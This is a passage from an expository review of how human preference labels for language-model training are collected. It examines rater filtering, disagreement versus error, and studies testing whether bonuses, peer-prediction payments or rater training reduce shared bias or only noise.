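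*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), by Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 models in live conversations. Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came second among British adults under 35 and tenth among those aged 55 or over. But many models had nearly equal scores, so a small difference in taste could move a model several places.

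Other studies found little difference between groups. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), people of different nationalities, ages and genders were about equally likely to support actions that displayed particular traits, though most participants lived in the United States or Britain. *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) found no significant effect of location, language or experience on people's preference for answers edited to reduce harm over unedited ones. Neither result conflicts with the five-country survey, because two groups can have the same average while their members disagree widely. Recruiting a balanced mix of nationalities therefore does not guarantee that a dataset will represent the range of people's views.

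Different groups also share some preferences. Readers in *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) favoured story morals from their own culture when people had written all the options, but they preferred morals written by AI in every condition tested. In that study, whatever made the AI versions attractive outweighed the cultural difference.

### How a gold question removes careful raters

Gold questions on contested matters can exclude raters because of their values. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019) describes a typical rule from a subjective task. Hidden test questions made up at least a fifth of each rater's judgements. The team removed anyone who failed more than a set share of them, such as 20%, and ignored their labels.

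Suppose a preference project adopts the 20% limit and gives each rater ten gold questions. Seven contain an obvious factual error. The other three resemble the pair about grief, and the team has marked the secular answer as correct. Of 100 raters, 80 prefer the secular answer on all three and 20 prefer the religious one.

| Rater | Expected gold score | Chance of staying on the project |
|---|---|---|
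| Always careful, prefers the secular answer | 100% | 100% |
| Guesses on a fifth of items, prefers the secular answer | 90% | 93% |
| Always careful, prefers the religious answer | 70% | 0% |

The project always loses careful raters who hold the minority view, though it usually keeps a rater who guesses. Opinion on such pairs was split 80 to 20, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.4. The remaining careful raters all agree, so training would push the gap much higher. The project also loses the 20 raters' work on code and arithmetic, where their religious views were irrelevant.

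This can happen even if no raters are removed. In the argument-quality project, raters received an alert whenever they failed a test question. A religious rater who wants to keep the job could learn from these alerts to choose the secular answer, and the team would mistake the rising gold score for successful training.

Filters based on agreement can do similar damage without an answer key. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three common filters on safety ratings from 123 people and a survey of 207 crowd workers. Earlier checks had identified the spammers in both datasets. The filters often removed genuine dissenters rather than spammers. Most spammers had label patterns like everyone else's, and the few who stood out tended to repeat one answer. Someone who always picks the most popular answer will still agree with other raters fairly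 often. Removing more than about 5% of raters generally moved the average labels away from those of the genuine raters.

Neither dataset contained comparisons of two answers, and the earlier checks may have misidentified some spammers. But the same problem arises with preference labels, because any filter that treats disagreement with the majority as a sign of poor work will penalise minority tastes. Fleisig and colleagues suggest relying on other evidence, such as time spent and test questions with unambiguous answers.

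Consistency checks can change the overall verdict, though they seem safer because they compare raters only with themselves. In a dataset examined in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, from 0 to 100. The more consistent half gave ratings 13 points higher on average, and removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Careful people may see more harm, but someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will also look consistent, because their scores have little room to vary. Such a filter would favour strict raters whether or not they were careful.

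### Why some disagreement is still error

A false statement is still false when raters disagree about it. In the Apollo 11 example, Michael Collins stayed in orbit no matter how many raters chose the answer that put him on the Moon. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a paper about toxic comments, separates disagreement that shrinks when raters have more time, context or expertise from disagreement that remains. By that test, the raters who never noticed the mistake were in error, but a rater who knew about it and put reassurance first may not have been.

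Some labels may express no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues found one person who rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a standard greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 cases in which someone had rated identical content at least 15 points apart, and judged that 25 reflected no real preference. They had picked those cases for their inconsistency, so the proportion doesn't show how common such labels are. Still, the finding suggests that recording every label as a viewpoint would preserve a lot of noise.

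Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate error from genuine disagreement in *VariErr NLI*. Four people judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label. At least a month later, they reviewed everyone's explanations, including their own, with the names removed. A label counted as an error if the people who gave it rejected all of their own explanations for it. By this test, about 15% of the distinct labels were errors. Removing them cut the total for 500 items from 878 to 749, an average of 1.5 per item, so much of the disagreement remained.

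The researchers chose items on which people were known to disagree, so these proportions won't apply directly to preference labels. Some people may also have changed their minds because a colleague's explanation persuaded them, though anonymity reduced the pressure to conform. The main obstacle is time, since the two rounds took each person about 41 hours, or roughly 20 minutes of combined work per item. A preference team could do this for a sample of disputed pairs, but hardly for a whole dataset.

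Another reason to record factual disagreement is that the minority may be right. If one rater in ten notices a false claim, that rater's label may be the only sign that the pair needs checking, and a majority vote would discard it. Keeping every label preserves minority judgments, but it doesn't help when every rater makes the same mistake.

### Strict keys for checkable faults, distributions for the rest

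A reasonable compromise is to use strict answer keys for faults that anyone can verify, such as an invented reference or an ignored instruction, and to record the spread of answers on everything else. Kraus and Kroll similarly propose resolving disagreement about how often a name appears in a document, but keeping disagreement about whether language is sexist, because that judgement draws on people's own beliefs.

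Gold questions can also allow for reasonable differences. *ARBEE* (2018), a project on recognising emotion from body movement, set an acceptable range for each test item and failed only raters whose answers fell outside it. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, researchers reviewed flagged raters by hand and considered whether a mistake on an attention check was reasonable, for example because the rater had chosen "Unsure" or explained the answer in a comment.

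Recording a distribution takes more raters than most projects use. If a fifth of people prefer the religious answer, three randomly chosen raters will all pick the secular one about half the time, and ten will do so about 11% of the time. Even with ten raters, the measured share will typically be off by about 13 percentage points. Röttger and colleagues say that representing a population's views on a single item takes dozens, if not hundreds, of raters. Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected at least ten labels for more than 2,500 sets of answers in the public dataset that accompanies their survey. Many teams instead delete contested items. *Omni-Reward* (2025), for example, dropped 15% of its samples because raters could not reach a consensus.

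Keeping every rater's label helps only if the reward model can represent disagreement. Under Bradley-Terry, a score gap of zero can mean either that everyone finds the two answers equally good or that raters are firmly split between them. *Diverging Preferences* tested reward models that predict a spread of scores for each answer as well as an average. On MultiPref, the best of these ranked a strongly divisive pair as more divisive than another pair 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An ordinary reward model scored 46%, and training it on every individual label instead of the majority label did not help. The new model predicted raters' choices about as well as the ordinary one, but 62% is still a weak signal of disagreement.

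Another method estimates a separate answer for each group of raters. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) tested this in *NUTMEG* with simulated data, placing 80% of raters in one group and 20% in another. As the groups disagreed on more items, standard methods lost more of the minority's answers. The group-based method recovered most of them and estimated individual raters' reliability more accurately. The method assumes the team knows which groups matter and that members of a group share one answer. The wide variation within countries makes the second assumption doubtful for preference labels.

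Distributions also affect how a team evaluates its models. For subjective tasks, Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring a model against each rater separately and averaging the results. A model that always picks the secular answer would score 100% against the majority vote but average 80% against individual raters, because the average includes the minority's preferences.

The two kinds of item are hard to separate because people disagree about which ones are factual. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 people's descriptions of how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion and some wanted unpopular views. A careful rater could therefore fail a gold question asking which answer is "more truthful" because they understand the word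 differently. Asking whether a cited article exists would avoid that problem.

Narrower questions don't settle how much each quality should count. Everyone can agree that the Apollo 11 answer contains a mistake and still disagree about whether the mistake outweighs the answer's warmth. If the team's answer key includes its own ruling on that trade-off, the team is prescribing a value judgement, even though the mistake itself is a fact.

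## Whether incentives reduce shared bias or only carelessness

If raters make the same mistake because none of them tries hard enough, a large enough bonus should correct it. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on 1,236 university students in Nairobi, using four well-known errors that push most people's answers the same way. Each student answered two questions for flat pay, then two questions on a different error with a bonus for a correct answer. The researchers randomly assigned each session a bonus of either about $1.30 or about $130, which was more than the median student's monthly income.

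The larger bonus made students work harder. They spent about 40% longer on each question than students offered the smaller bonus. Time spent rose in every task, but their answers hardly improved.

One task was a reflection test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10, but it costs 5. Another task asked for the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. Only 1% of the women screened have it, so the chance is about 8%. People who neglect that base rate give much higher figures. A card task asked students which of four cards to turn over to test an if-then rule. People often overlook a card that could prove the rule false. The researchers gave the base-rate and card problems in both an abstract and a more intuitive version.

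| Task | Correct with $1.30 bonus | Change with $130 bonus | Upper end of 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection test | 38% | +10 points | +18 points |
| Base rates, given as percentages | 11% | −3 points | +4 points |
| Base rates, given as numbers of people | 25% | +8 points | +18 points |
| Card task, abstract | 19% | −5 points | +3 points |
| Card task, as a legal drinking age | 59% | +3 points | +14 points |

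Only the improvement on the reflection test was statistically significant. The fourth error was anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. Students generated a number close to either 20 or 80 from their phone number and year of birth. They then estimated quantities between 0 and 100, such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter. Students with the high number gave estimates about 30 points higher than those with the low number, whichever bonus they were offered.

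The reflection test probably improved because its mistakes are easy to check. A student who tries 10 for the ball gets 110 for the bat and a total of 120, not the 110 given in the problem. Someone who doesn't realise that the base rate matters has no similar way to notice the mistake, however long they spend on the problem. Enke and colleagues similarly conclude that effort helps people resist a first intuition but doesn't give them the right way of looking at a problem. Among students with the same pay, an extra minute on a question was associated with an increase of only about one percentage point in the chance of getting it right.

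The researchers also asked 68 people, mostly experimental economists, to predict the results. On average, the forecasters expected the small bonus to improve performance by about a quarter over flat pay, and the large bonus to improve it by another quarter. Teams that plan to improve their labels with bonuses may be similarly optimistic.

The students answered only a few questions, with no training or feedback, whereas preference raters may judge hundreds of pairs. The questions also had correct answers, so the results are not evidence about matters of taste. But the bonus was far larger than a vendor could afford for a single label, so a team probably could not remove such errors just by paying more.

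### Pay and the spread of answers

Camerer and Hogarth (1999) found the same pattern across many tasks in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, a review of 74 studies that varied how much people could earn for good performance. Most often, pay made no difference to average performance. But it often made answers less scattered, mainly by reducing the number of extreme answers, which Camerer and Hogarth attribute to people who weren't thinking or trying.

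In one study, people stated how much something was worth to them. Higher stakes halved the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary, but left the average valuation unchanged, so an average that was too high would have stayed too high. In preference annotation, the equivalent would be fewer random clicks with no change in a bias the raters share, such as a preference for long answers.

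Pay raised average performance on tasks that mainly required attention, such as clerical work and memory tests. In a study of auditing, people who earned money for correct answers recalled 12.0 of 28 items on average, compared with 9.8 for those on a flat fee. When both groups only had to recognise the items on a list, the averages were closer, at 16.3 and 15.8.

In a few studies, pay made performance worse. One study gave participants a simple formula for predicting which students had won honours and told them it was right 70% of the time. Unpaid participants mostly used it and got 66% right. Those paid for accuracy more often abandoned it for their own judgement and got 63% right. A bonus could likewise encourage raters to second-guess a sound written rule.

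Camerer and Hogarth call their review informal, and it includes some studies in which pay reduced anchoring. A later analysis of economics experiments, which VoxEU's *How financial incentives affect performance* summarises, also found mixed results. Correlations between pay and performance were commonly between 0 and 0.2, and some were negative.

Reducing carelessness can strengthen a shared bias in the labels. Suppose raters guess at random on a fifth of pairs and read the rest. When they read, they judge 95% of ordinary pairs correctly, but only 30% of misleading pairs, in which the wrong answer is polished. If a bonus gets them to read every pair, their accuracy rises from 86% to 95% on ordinary pairs but falls from 34% to 30% on misleading ones, because random guesses were right half the time. If one pair in ten is misleading, overall accuracy still rises from about 81% to 88.5%, so a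 team that measured only overall accuracy would miss the decline on misleading pairs.

### When bonuses improve crowd work

Experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, come closer to paid annotation. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) planted 20 spelling mistakes in an article and paid workers 50 cents to find them. When workers could earn a $1 bonus for finding at least 75% of the typos that other workers found, they found 1.3 more on average. A bonus also helped people spot small differences between pairs of images.

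Bonus pay helped much less on two other tasks. Workers copying out handwriting already got about 95% of words right, which left little room for improvement. Workers transcribing speech in heavy accents got only 75% right, yet none of three bonus schemes helped. For more than 80% of the words, the share of workers who got the word right stayed within about five points of the share without a bonus, so the same words remained hard. These figures count only correct words, not what workers typed instead, so we can't tell from them whether people misheard in the same way.

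Ho and colleagues suggest that bonuses work only when extra effort improves the result. In the typo task, each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more typos found, while in the transcription task time and accuracy were unrelated. Before offering a bonus, they recommend running a small trial at fixed pay and comparing the time people spend with the quality of their work. A preference team could do the same with pairs that contain a known fault. The comparison is only a guide, since slower workers may also be more conscientious.

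The size of the bonus matters too. Five cents made little difference in the typo task, and each additional dollar was associated with about 1.4 more typos found. Giving everyone the extra dollar unconditionally worked about as well as the bonus but cost $1.50 per worker instead of $0.97. Flat pay may still have encouraged care because requesters on Mechanical Turk can reject poor work and refuse to pay. When Ho and colleagues guaranteed the basic payment for finding a single typo, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer typos. Preference raters who could lose their place on a project already have a similar incentive, so a bonus may add less for them than for raters who don't face that risk.

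Other studies found that higher pay alone did not improve quality. Mason and Watts report that it led workers to do more tasks but not to do them better, apparently because workers who earned more also came to think their work was worth more. They also found that a quota system produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate. In *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, bonus size alone did not affect quality, but quality rose when the bonus increased between two tasks and fell when it decreased. Ho and colleagues point out that even the smallest bonus in that study was four times the basic payment, so it may already have drawn out as much effort as workers would give.

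These experiments mostly measured how many answers were right. A second reader often catches a typo that the first one missed. For errors like this, a bonus and an extra worker bring the same improvement, so a preference annotation team can compare their costs. The results don't show whether a bonus would help when every reader misses the same thing.

### Rewards for agreement

*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, by Shaw, Horton and Chen, compared 14 ways of motivating workers. The 2,055 people who finished the task answered five questions about a website's content. Only two schemes clearly beat the control group, each by about half a correct answer out of five. One threatened a penalty for disagreeing with other workers, and the other used the wording of the Bayesian truth serum. Rewarding accuracy did not clearly help.

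The researchers never computed any truth-serum scores, so the improvement must have come from the instructions or from the extra question about what other people would answer. Faltings and colleagues report that Shaw and his co-authors similarly concluded that thinking about other people's responses makes workers more objective. The failure of accuracy pay is less informative because the bonus was only 3 cents on top of a 30-cent base payment. Judging by the typo task, that may have been too little to change anyone's behaviour.

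In *Enhancing Reliability Using Peer Consistency Evaluation in Human Computation* (2013), Huang and Fu had workers count the nouns in a list of 30 English words. A bonus for matching another randomly chosen worker improved accuracy more than a bonus for matching the correct answer. Telling workers that their answers would become the standard for judging others also helped, even when nobody evaluated their work.

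This is encouraging for teams without an answer key, but Faltings and colleagues point out that neither study used a task in which one answer was much more likely than the others. Paying for agreement favours the popular answer, so a test of shared bias needs a task in which that answer is wrong.

### Counting devices after a misleading hint

The best evidence that pay can correct a shared bias comes from an experiment by Faltings and colleagues. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to count the cameras, camcorders, binoculars and phones in a photograph of a crowd. The correct count was 34. Some workers first read that such images contained 60 devices on average, others read that the average was 34, and others got no hint.

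The researchers measured error as the gap between a group's average answer and 34. Individual slips partly cancel out in an average, so this gap reflects shared bias much more closely than a count of correct answers would.

| Payment | Error with no hint | Error with hint of 60 | Error with hint of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat 5 cents | 1.07 | 5.63 | 2.94 |
| Bonus for a "reasonable" count | 2.25 | 6.66 | 9.10 |
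| Bonus for agreement | 0.35 | 3.34 | 2.42 |
| Peer Truth Serum | not tested | 0.80 | 2.17 |
| Bayesian truth serum wording | 7.23 | 11.74 | 8.16 |

Under flat pay, the false hint raised the error from 1.07 to 5.63. Paying for simple agreement lowered it to 3.34, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Under the Peer Truth Serum, which pays more for matching on an unexpected answer, the error fell to 0.80, a significant improvement (p = 0.009). The difference between the two peer bonuses fell just short of significance (p = 0.06), so the evidence that paying more for unexpected answers reduced the error further is weaker.

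The researchers simplified the formula so that workers could understand it. Everyone on the scheme received 1 cent, plus a bonus if their count was within one of another worker's. The bonus was 1 cent if the matching count was close to the supposed average given as a hint, and 6 cents otherwise. Workers therefore had little to gain from relying on the hint, and counting the devices properly was a sensible way to match someone else.

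This was a large correction of a bias that extra workers would not have removed, but it came from a single photograph. The researchers also ran the treatments one after another, each in two batches of 50 tasks, to stop workers from choosing between payment schemes. The groups therefore worked at different times, so differences between them may partly reflect who was online.

Another group of workers, who got the false hint and a flat payment of 1 cent with no bonus, had an error of 2.84, about half that of the group paid 5 cents. There is no obvious reason a lower flat payment would make people count better, so the difference probably came from the mix of workers or from chance. The Peer Truth Serum reduced the error by about 2 devices relative to the 1-cent group, compared with nearly 5 relative to the 5-cent group. The results for the vague bonus are also erratic, since workers who got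 the correct hint did worse than those who got the false one.

The payment rule also depended on a bias the experimenters had planted. They knew the hint would pull answers towards 60, so they could pay six times as much for matches away from that number. The instructions may themselves have warned workers not to trust the average. Faltings and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires knowing the likely bias. A preference team that knew which way its raters lean could also warn them directly.

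The Bayesian truth serum treatment used the same text as Shaw, Horton and Chen but had the opposite result, producing the largest error of any scheme both without a hint and with the hint of 60. Workers seem to have found it confusing. About 29% called the task difficult, compared with 9% under the other schemes, and fewer thought the instructions were clear. The wording's benefit in the earlier study may therefore not carry over to other tasks.

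### Paying people not to overclaim

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, calculated truth-serum scores and paid people according to them. Participants read lists of names, brands and scientific terms and marked those they recognised. A third of the items were invented, so any claim to recognise one of these was false. People may overclaim to look knowledgeable or because they read carelessly, and both causes produce errors in the same direction.

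The researchers paid some participants according to their truth-serum scores and paid control groups amounts that didn't depend on honesty. They also offered some people in each group a few cents for every item they claimed to recognise, which gave those people a reason to lie.

| Experiment | Payment per item claimed | Invented items claimed, control | Invented items claimed, truth serum |
|---|---|---|---|
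| First (133 people) | None | 20% | 14% |
| First | 10 cents | 42% | 14% |
| Second (117 people) | None | 24% | 13% |
| Second | 25 cents | 55% | 16% |

When participants in the first experiment were not paid for claiming items, they recognised almost the same share of real items under both schemes (58% and 57%), so the truth serum had not simply made them reluctant to claim anything. Truth-serum participants also spent nearly a minute longer on the questionnaire, which suggests some of the improvement came from participants taking more care.

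The instructions had told people that honest answers would score higher, so they might have been responding to that assurance instead of the money. In a third experiment, 27 people saw what they earned after each answer but were not told how the scoring worked or asked to be honest. They claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on, so the payments themselves seem to have had an effect. However, the scores came from an earlier group that had mostly answered honestly, so in practice they worked rather like an answer key.

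Even when paid for honesty under the truth serum, 54% of people in the second experiment claimed to know the invented grammatical term "interjunction", 43% the invented film *Sister Act 3: Soul Remedy* and 36% the invented film *School for Dogs*. No more than 20% claimed to know any of the other 17 invented items. Weaver and Prelec suggest that many people sincerely took these three for real, because they resemble "interjection", the two *Sister Act* films and *Hotel for Dogs*. Three items noticed after the fact are weak evidence, but they illustrate a limit of paying for honesty, which gives someone who sincerely believes that an item is real no reason to change their answer. An AI answer that cites an invented article by a real scientist in a real journal could mislead honest raters in the same way.

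The truth serum also reduced a bias that arises when choices have no consequences. Weaver and Prelec asked people to vote on giving $4 each to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US government agency. When the majority decision was binding, 44% voted to donate, compared with 76% when the vote was hypothetical. Among people whose hypothetical votes earned truth-serum payments, the figure was 47%. Each group had only about 30 people, but the gap between 76% and 47% is large.

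Other research shows the same tendency to overstate. In a study that Camerer and Hogarth describe, 31% of people said they would buy a product such as a juicer or a calculator, but only 9% did when the purchase was real. Preference raters usually judge answers to someone else's question and never have to use them. They might praise a long, thorough answer that they wouldn't finish if the question were their own. If so, paying for honest reports could move their labels closer to what real users want, but the donation vote differs too much from preference rating to show that it would.

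### Which shared biases pay can reduce

The two anchoring experiments seem to conflict. In Nairobi, a bonus of a month's income did not reduce the effect of an irrelevant number on students' answers, while on Mechanical Turk a few cents apparently removed most of it. The most likely explanation is that the Mechanical Turk workers could find the right answer by looking at the photograph again. More effort couldn't help a student who didn't know how long light takes to reach Jupiter, because the student had only the anchor to guess from.

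Raters could avoid some errors in preference annotation by taking more care. A hurried rater who picks the longer answer without reading it could read it first, and a rater who misses a broken link could click it. Pay that rewards such care may reduce the bias that these shortcuts produce.

Pay can be useful without removing such a bias completely. Suppose a polished wrong answer attracts 70% of hurried raters but only 20% of those who read carefully. If raters read 30% of pairs carefully, 55% of their labels are wrong, and a majority vote of nine picks the wrong answer about 62% of the time. If a bonus raises careful reading to 80%, only 30% of labels are wrong, and the vote is wrong about 10% of the time. The bonus brings wrong labels below half, so voting reduces the error rate instead of increasing it.

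A bonus that only makes raters more careful does nothing if a polished answer fools careful readers as often as hurried ones. This can happen when a false medical claim matches a common belief, or when code has a flaw that only a specialist would notice. The bonus also doesn't help raters who misread the guidelines, because they already believe they are giving the answer the team wants. In both cases, raters lack knowledge, so money can help only if it leads them to look things up or if the team spends it on better-qualified people.

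The Apollo 11 example shows why a team needs to know why its raters miss errors. A rater who didn't check the claim about Michael Collins might check it for a bonus, since the fact is easy to find. A rater who checks only claims that look doubtful may never question this one, because Collins was on the mission. A bonus for general care might not help that rater, but a bonus for finding factual errors would give them a reason to check every name. To award that bonus, someone has to know where the errors are.

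The Prolific experiment by Liu, Cai and colleagues used real preference pairs, but every group was offered a bonus, so it can't establish how much pay reduces shared bias in preference labels. The evidence that pay can correct raters' avoidable shortcuts therefore comes mainly from the counting and overclaiming experiments. That claim is plausible, but much less well supported than the finding that pay often reduces scattered, careless answers.

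## Whether training reduces shared bias or only inconsistency

Financial incentives do little to correct mistakes that raters don't know they are making. Training seems better suited to these mistakes, because a team can describe them and show raters how to avoid them. One of the clearest tests of training comes from forecasting, where events eventually show who was right. Between 2011 and 2015, the US intelligence community sponsored a tournament in which thousands of people estimated the chances of events such as Serbia becoming a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011.

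The researchers randomly assigned some forecasters to a tutorial on probability. It warned them about overconfidence, favouring evidence that confirms their existing beliefs, and neglecting base rates (how often similar events happen). The tutorial made forecasts more accurate. Its designers meant it to reduce bias, but Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) found in *Bias, Information, Noise* that nearly all of the gain came from reducing noise.

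### Separating bias from noise in forecasts

Satopää and colleagues explain their terms with a game in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters state the chance of two heads. Before anyone sees a toss, the chance is 25%. A forecaster who sees the first toss will say 50% after a head and 0% after a tail. These forecasts vary because the forecaster has real information.

Now suppose the forecaster sees the first toss but wrongly believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time. The forecasts are then 60% or 0%, which average 30%, so they are biased upwards. Another forecaster mistakes an unrelated coin for the first toss and also says 50% or 0%. Those forecasts average the correct 25% but have no connection with the outcome, so their variation is noise.

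For real events, the model assumes a hidden score, Z*, that sums up everything bearing on the event. The event happens if Z* is above zero. Each forecaster forms an impression of that score, Z, and the model defines three quantities:

bias = average of Z − average of Z*

information = covariance of Z and Z*

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. The researchers can estimate all three quantities for a group from its forecasts on many events with known outcomes, even though nobody can observe Z or Z* directly. They calculate how much each one contributes to the difference between two groups' Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better.

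The table shows the results for forecasts made 30 days before the outcome.

| Comparison | Brier score reduction from less bias | From more information | From less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, people working alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training, people in teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Teamwork, untrained people | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Teamwork, trained people | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |

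Untrained forecasters working alone overestimated the probability of changes from the status quo, with a bias of 0.46 on the model's scale, compared with 0.45 for trained forecasters. Removing all the bias would have cut the untrained group's Brier score by about 33%, and removing all the noise would have cut it by about 50%. Training achieved roughly a fortieth of the possible gain from removing bias and an eighth of the possible gain from removing noise.

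Satopää and colleagues suspect that the tutorial helped people turn vague hunches such as "very likely" into numbers. Someone who knows that 95% means odds of 19 to 1 and 90% means 9 to 1 will probably use those numbers more consistently. Starting from a base rate also steadies a forecast. Correcting the bias, though, takes skill and effort on every new question, because the forecaster has to pick a suitable set of past events and find out how often they led to change. The researchers warn that they are offering these explanations with the benefit of hindsight.

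The result also depends on what the model counts as noise. Suppose forecasters say 95% for events that happen 80% of the time, and 5% for an equal number of events that happen 20% of the time. They are all overconfident in the same way, but their average forecast is right, so the model treats the error as noise. Since the tutorial warned against overconfidence, some of the "noise" it removed may have been this systematic error. Noise in the model can also include misconceptions that forecasters share about a particular event. If everyone misreads one poll upwards and another downwards, the errors may cancel across events, but adding forecasters would correct neither. The figures therefore show that training barely affected one uniform tendency, expecting too much change, but they don't show that everything else it improved was random.

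Training that reduces noise can strengthen a shared bias in preference labels, as can a bonus that reduces guessing. Suppose the longer of two answers is half a point worse in quality, but raters unknowingly add a point for length, so it seems half a point better. If their impressions of the difference vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, about 69% of raters choose the worse answer, and two raters agree 57% of the time. Training that halves the random variation raises agreement to 73%, but 84% of raters now choose the worse answer. If the answers were equally long, the same training would raise accuracy from 69% to 84%.

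Teamwork did reduce the forecasters' bias, although it too worked mainly by reducing noise. The organisers had warned teams about groupthink and told them to take opposing arguments seriously, and Satopää and colleagues suggest that bias fell because of this second-guessing. The result is encouraging for calibration sessions, but a session in which raters learn the leader's ruling gives them less reason to challenge a belief they all share.

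### Warning people about typical errors

Long before preference annotation existed, employers tried to improve staff appraisals by teaching managers about typical rating errors, an approach psychologists call rater error training. One such error is halo error, which means letting one overall impression influence every separate score, as when a rater who likes an answer's tone also marks it as accurate. Another is leniency, which means giving nearly everyone high marks.

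*Training Managers to Minimize Rating Errors in the Observation of Behavior* (Latham, Wexley and Pursell, 1975) describes an early experiment with impressive results. The researchers randomly assigned 60 managers at a large company to a workshop, a group discussion or no training. In the workshop, managers watched films of another manager misjudging job candidates. They rated the candidates themselves, guessed the filmed manager's ratings and discussed the reasons for these ratings. The discussion group defined the same errors, thought of examples and proposed solutions, but didn't practice with films.

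Six months later, all the managers rated new candidates on film. Half of each group saw one version of the film and half saw the other. In one test, the same average applicant followed either a strong applicant or a weak one. A group without this bias would give the applicant the same average rating in both versions. The table shows the gaps between the two versions on a nine-point scale.

| Difference between the two versions | No training | Discussion | Workshop |
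|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant follows a weak candidate rather than a strong one | 3.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Candidate has a middle-class background rather than a disadvantaged one | 2.5 | −0.4 | 1.0 |
| Candidate's file is favourable rather than unfavourable, when rating education | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Candidate's good answers come first rather than last | −0.2 | −2.3 | −0.5 |

These are gaps between group averages, so they measure shared bias rather than individual slips. Latham and colleagues report that the untrained managers showed three of the four biases, while the workshop group showed none. The discussion group showed none of those three but had a new one, giving too much weight to whatever came last.

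Only ten managers saw each version. Compared with the gaps among untrained managers, the workshop group's gap was smaller by clearly more than chance would produce only in the first row. Equal ratings may still be inaccurate. The workshop group gave the average applicant 5.8 and 5.9, well above the untrained managers' overall average of about 4.8, and the experiment had no independent score to show which group was closer to what he deserved.

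Later researchers added that comparison. Stamoulis (1990), in *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training*, recounts that Borman reused the workshop format in 1979, compared the trainees' ratings with experts' scores, and found no improvement in accuracy. In 1980, Bernardin and Pence found that people who had received error training were less accurate than people with no training.

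Bernardin and Pence's explanation was that trainees had learned a new pattern of answering. Someone who hears that raters are usually too generous can lower every score, and someone who hears about halo can spread out each employee's scores, without looking more closely at the work. These changes make ratings less accurate when the original scores were right, because a good employee may be good at everything, and a company that selects its staff carefully may have few poor ones.

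A warning about length could have the same effect on preference labels. Suppose the longer answer is better in 60 of 100 pairs. Before the warning, raters choose it in 55 of those 60 pairs and in 20 of the other 40, so they choose the longer answer 75 times and are right 75 times. After the warning, they choose it in 40 of the 60 and in 12 of the 40. They are now right only 68 times, even though the bias seems to have shrunk because they choose the longer answer 52 times, which is closer to the correct 60.

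A team that tracks only the share of long answers chosen would miss this. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* (1989) pooled ten appraisal studies with 1,096 participants and found an average correlation of 0.05 between accuracy and the usual measures of halo, leniency and narrow scoring. It therefore advises against using such measures as a substitute for accuracy.

Error training doesn't always do harm. *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats*, an experiment with 144 people, found that it had virtually no effect on accuracy. But it can make better training less effective. In *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, Pulakos (1983) randomly assigned 108 people to different kinds of preparation. Training people to rate accurately improved accuracy and reduced leniency, while error training reduced only halo. People who received both did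 worse than those who received accuracy training alone.

### Teaching a standard through practice and feedback

The accuracy training that Pulakos tested is a type of frame-of-reference training. The trainer defines each quality that raters will judge and describes good, average and poor examples. Trainees rate practice cases, and the trainer then reveals and explains the target scores, which usually come from experts. Preference teams do much the same when they give raters practice items with researchers' labels and explanations.

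Rater training has a good overall record. Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, compared the effects of four kinds of training on halo, leniency and two forms of accuracy. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, updated that review with more than four times as many studies and confirmed that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy. The size of the improvement depended on how researchers measured accuracy, and a measure devised by Borman was among those that improved most.

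Borman's measure correlates a rater's scores with the target scores. As Stamoulis points out, a correlation does not measure the distance between the two. If the targets for three employees are 3, 4 and 5 and every rater gives 5, 6 and 7, the correlation is perfect, although every score is two points too high. Raters can therefore improve greatly on this measure without becoming any less lenient as a group.

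Other measures divide accuracy into four parts. Elevation concerns a rater's overall generosity, and the other three concern differences between employees, differences between qualities, and each employee's particular strengths and weaknesses. In Stamoulis's own experiment, frame-of-reference training improved those three but not elevation, the part that would reveal a uniformly generous group. The three improvements could come from correcting either shared or individual errors, because researchers calculate these scores separately for each rater. To tell which, they would have to average the group's ratings before comparing them with the target.

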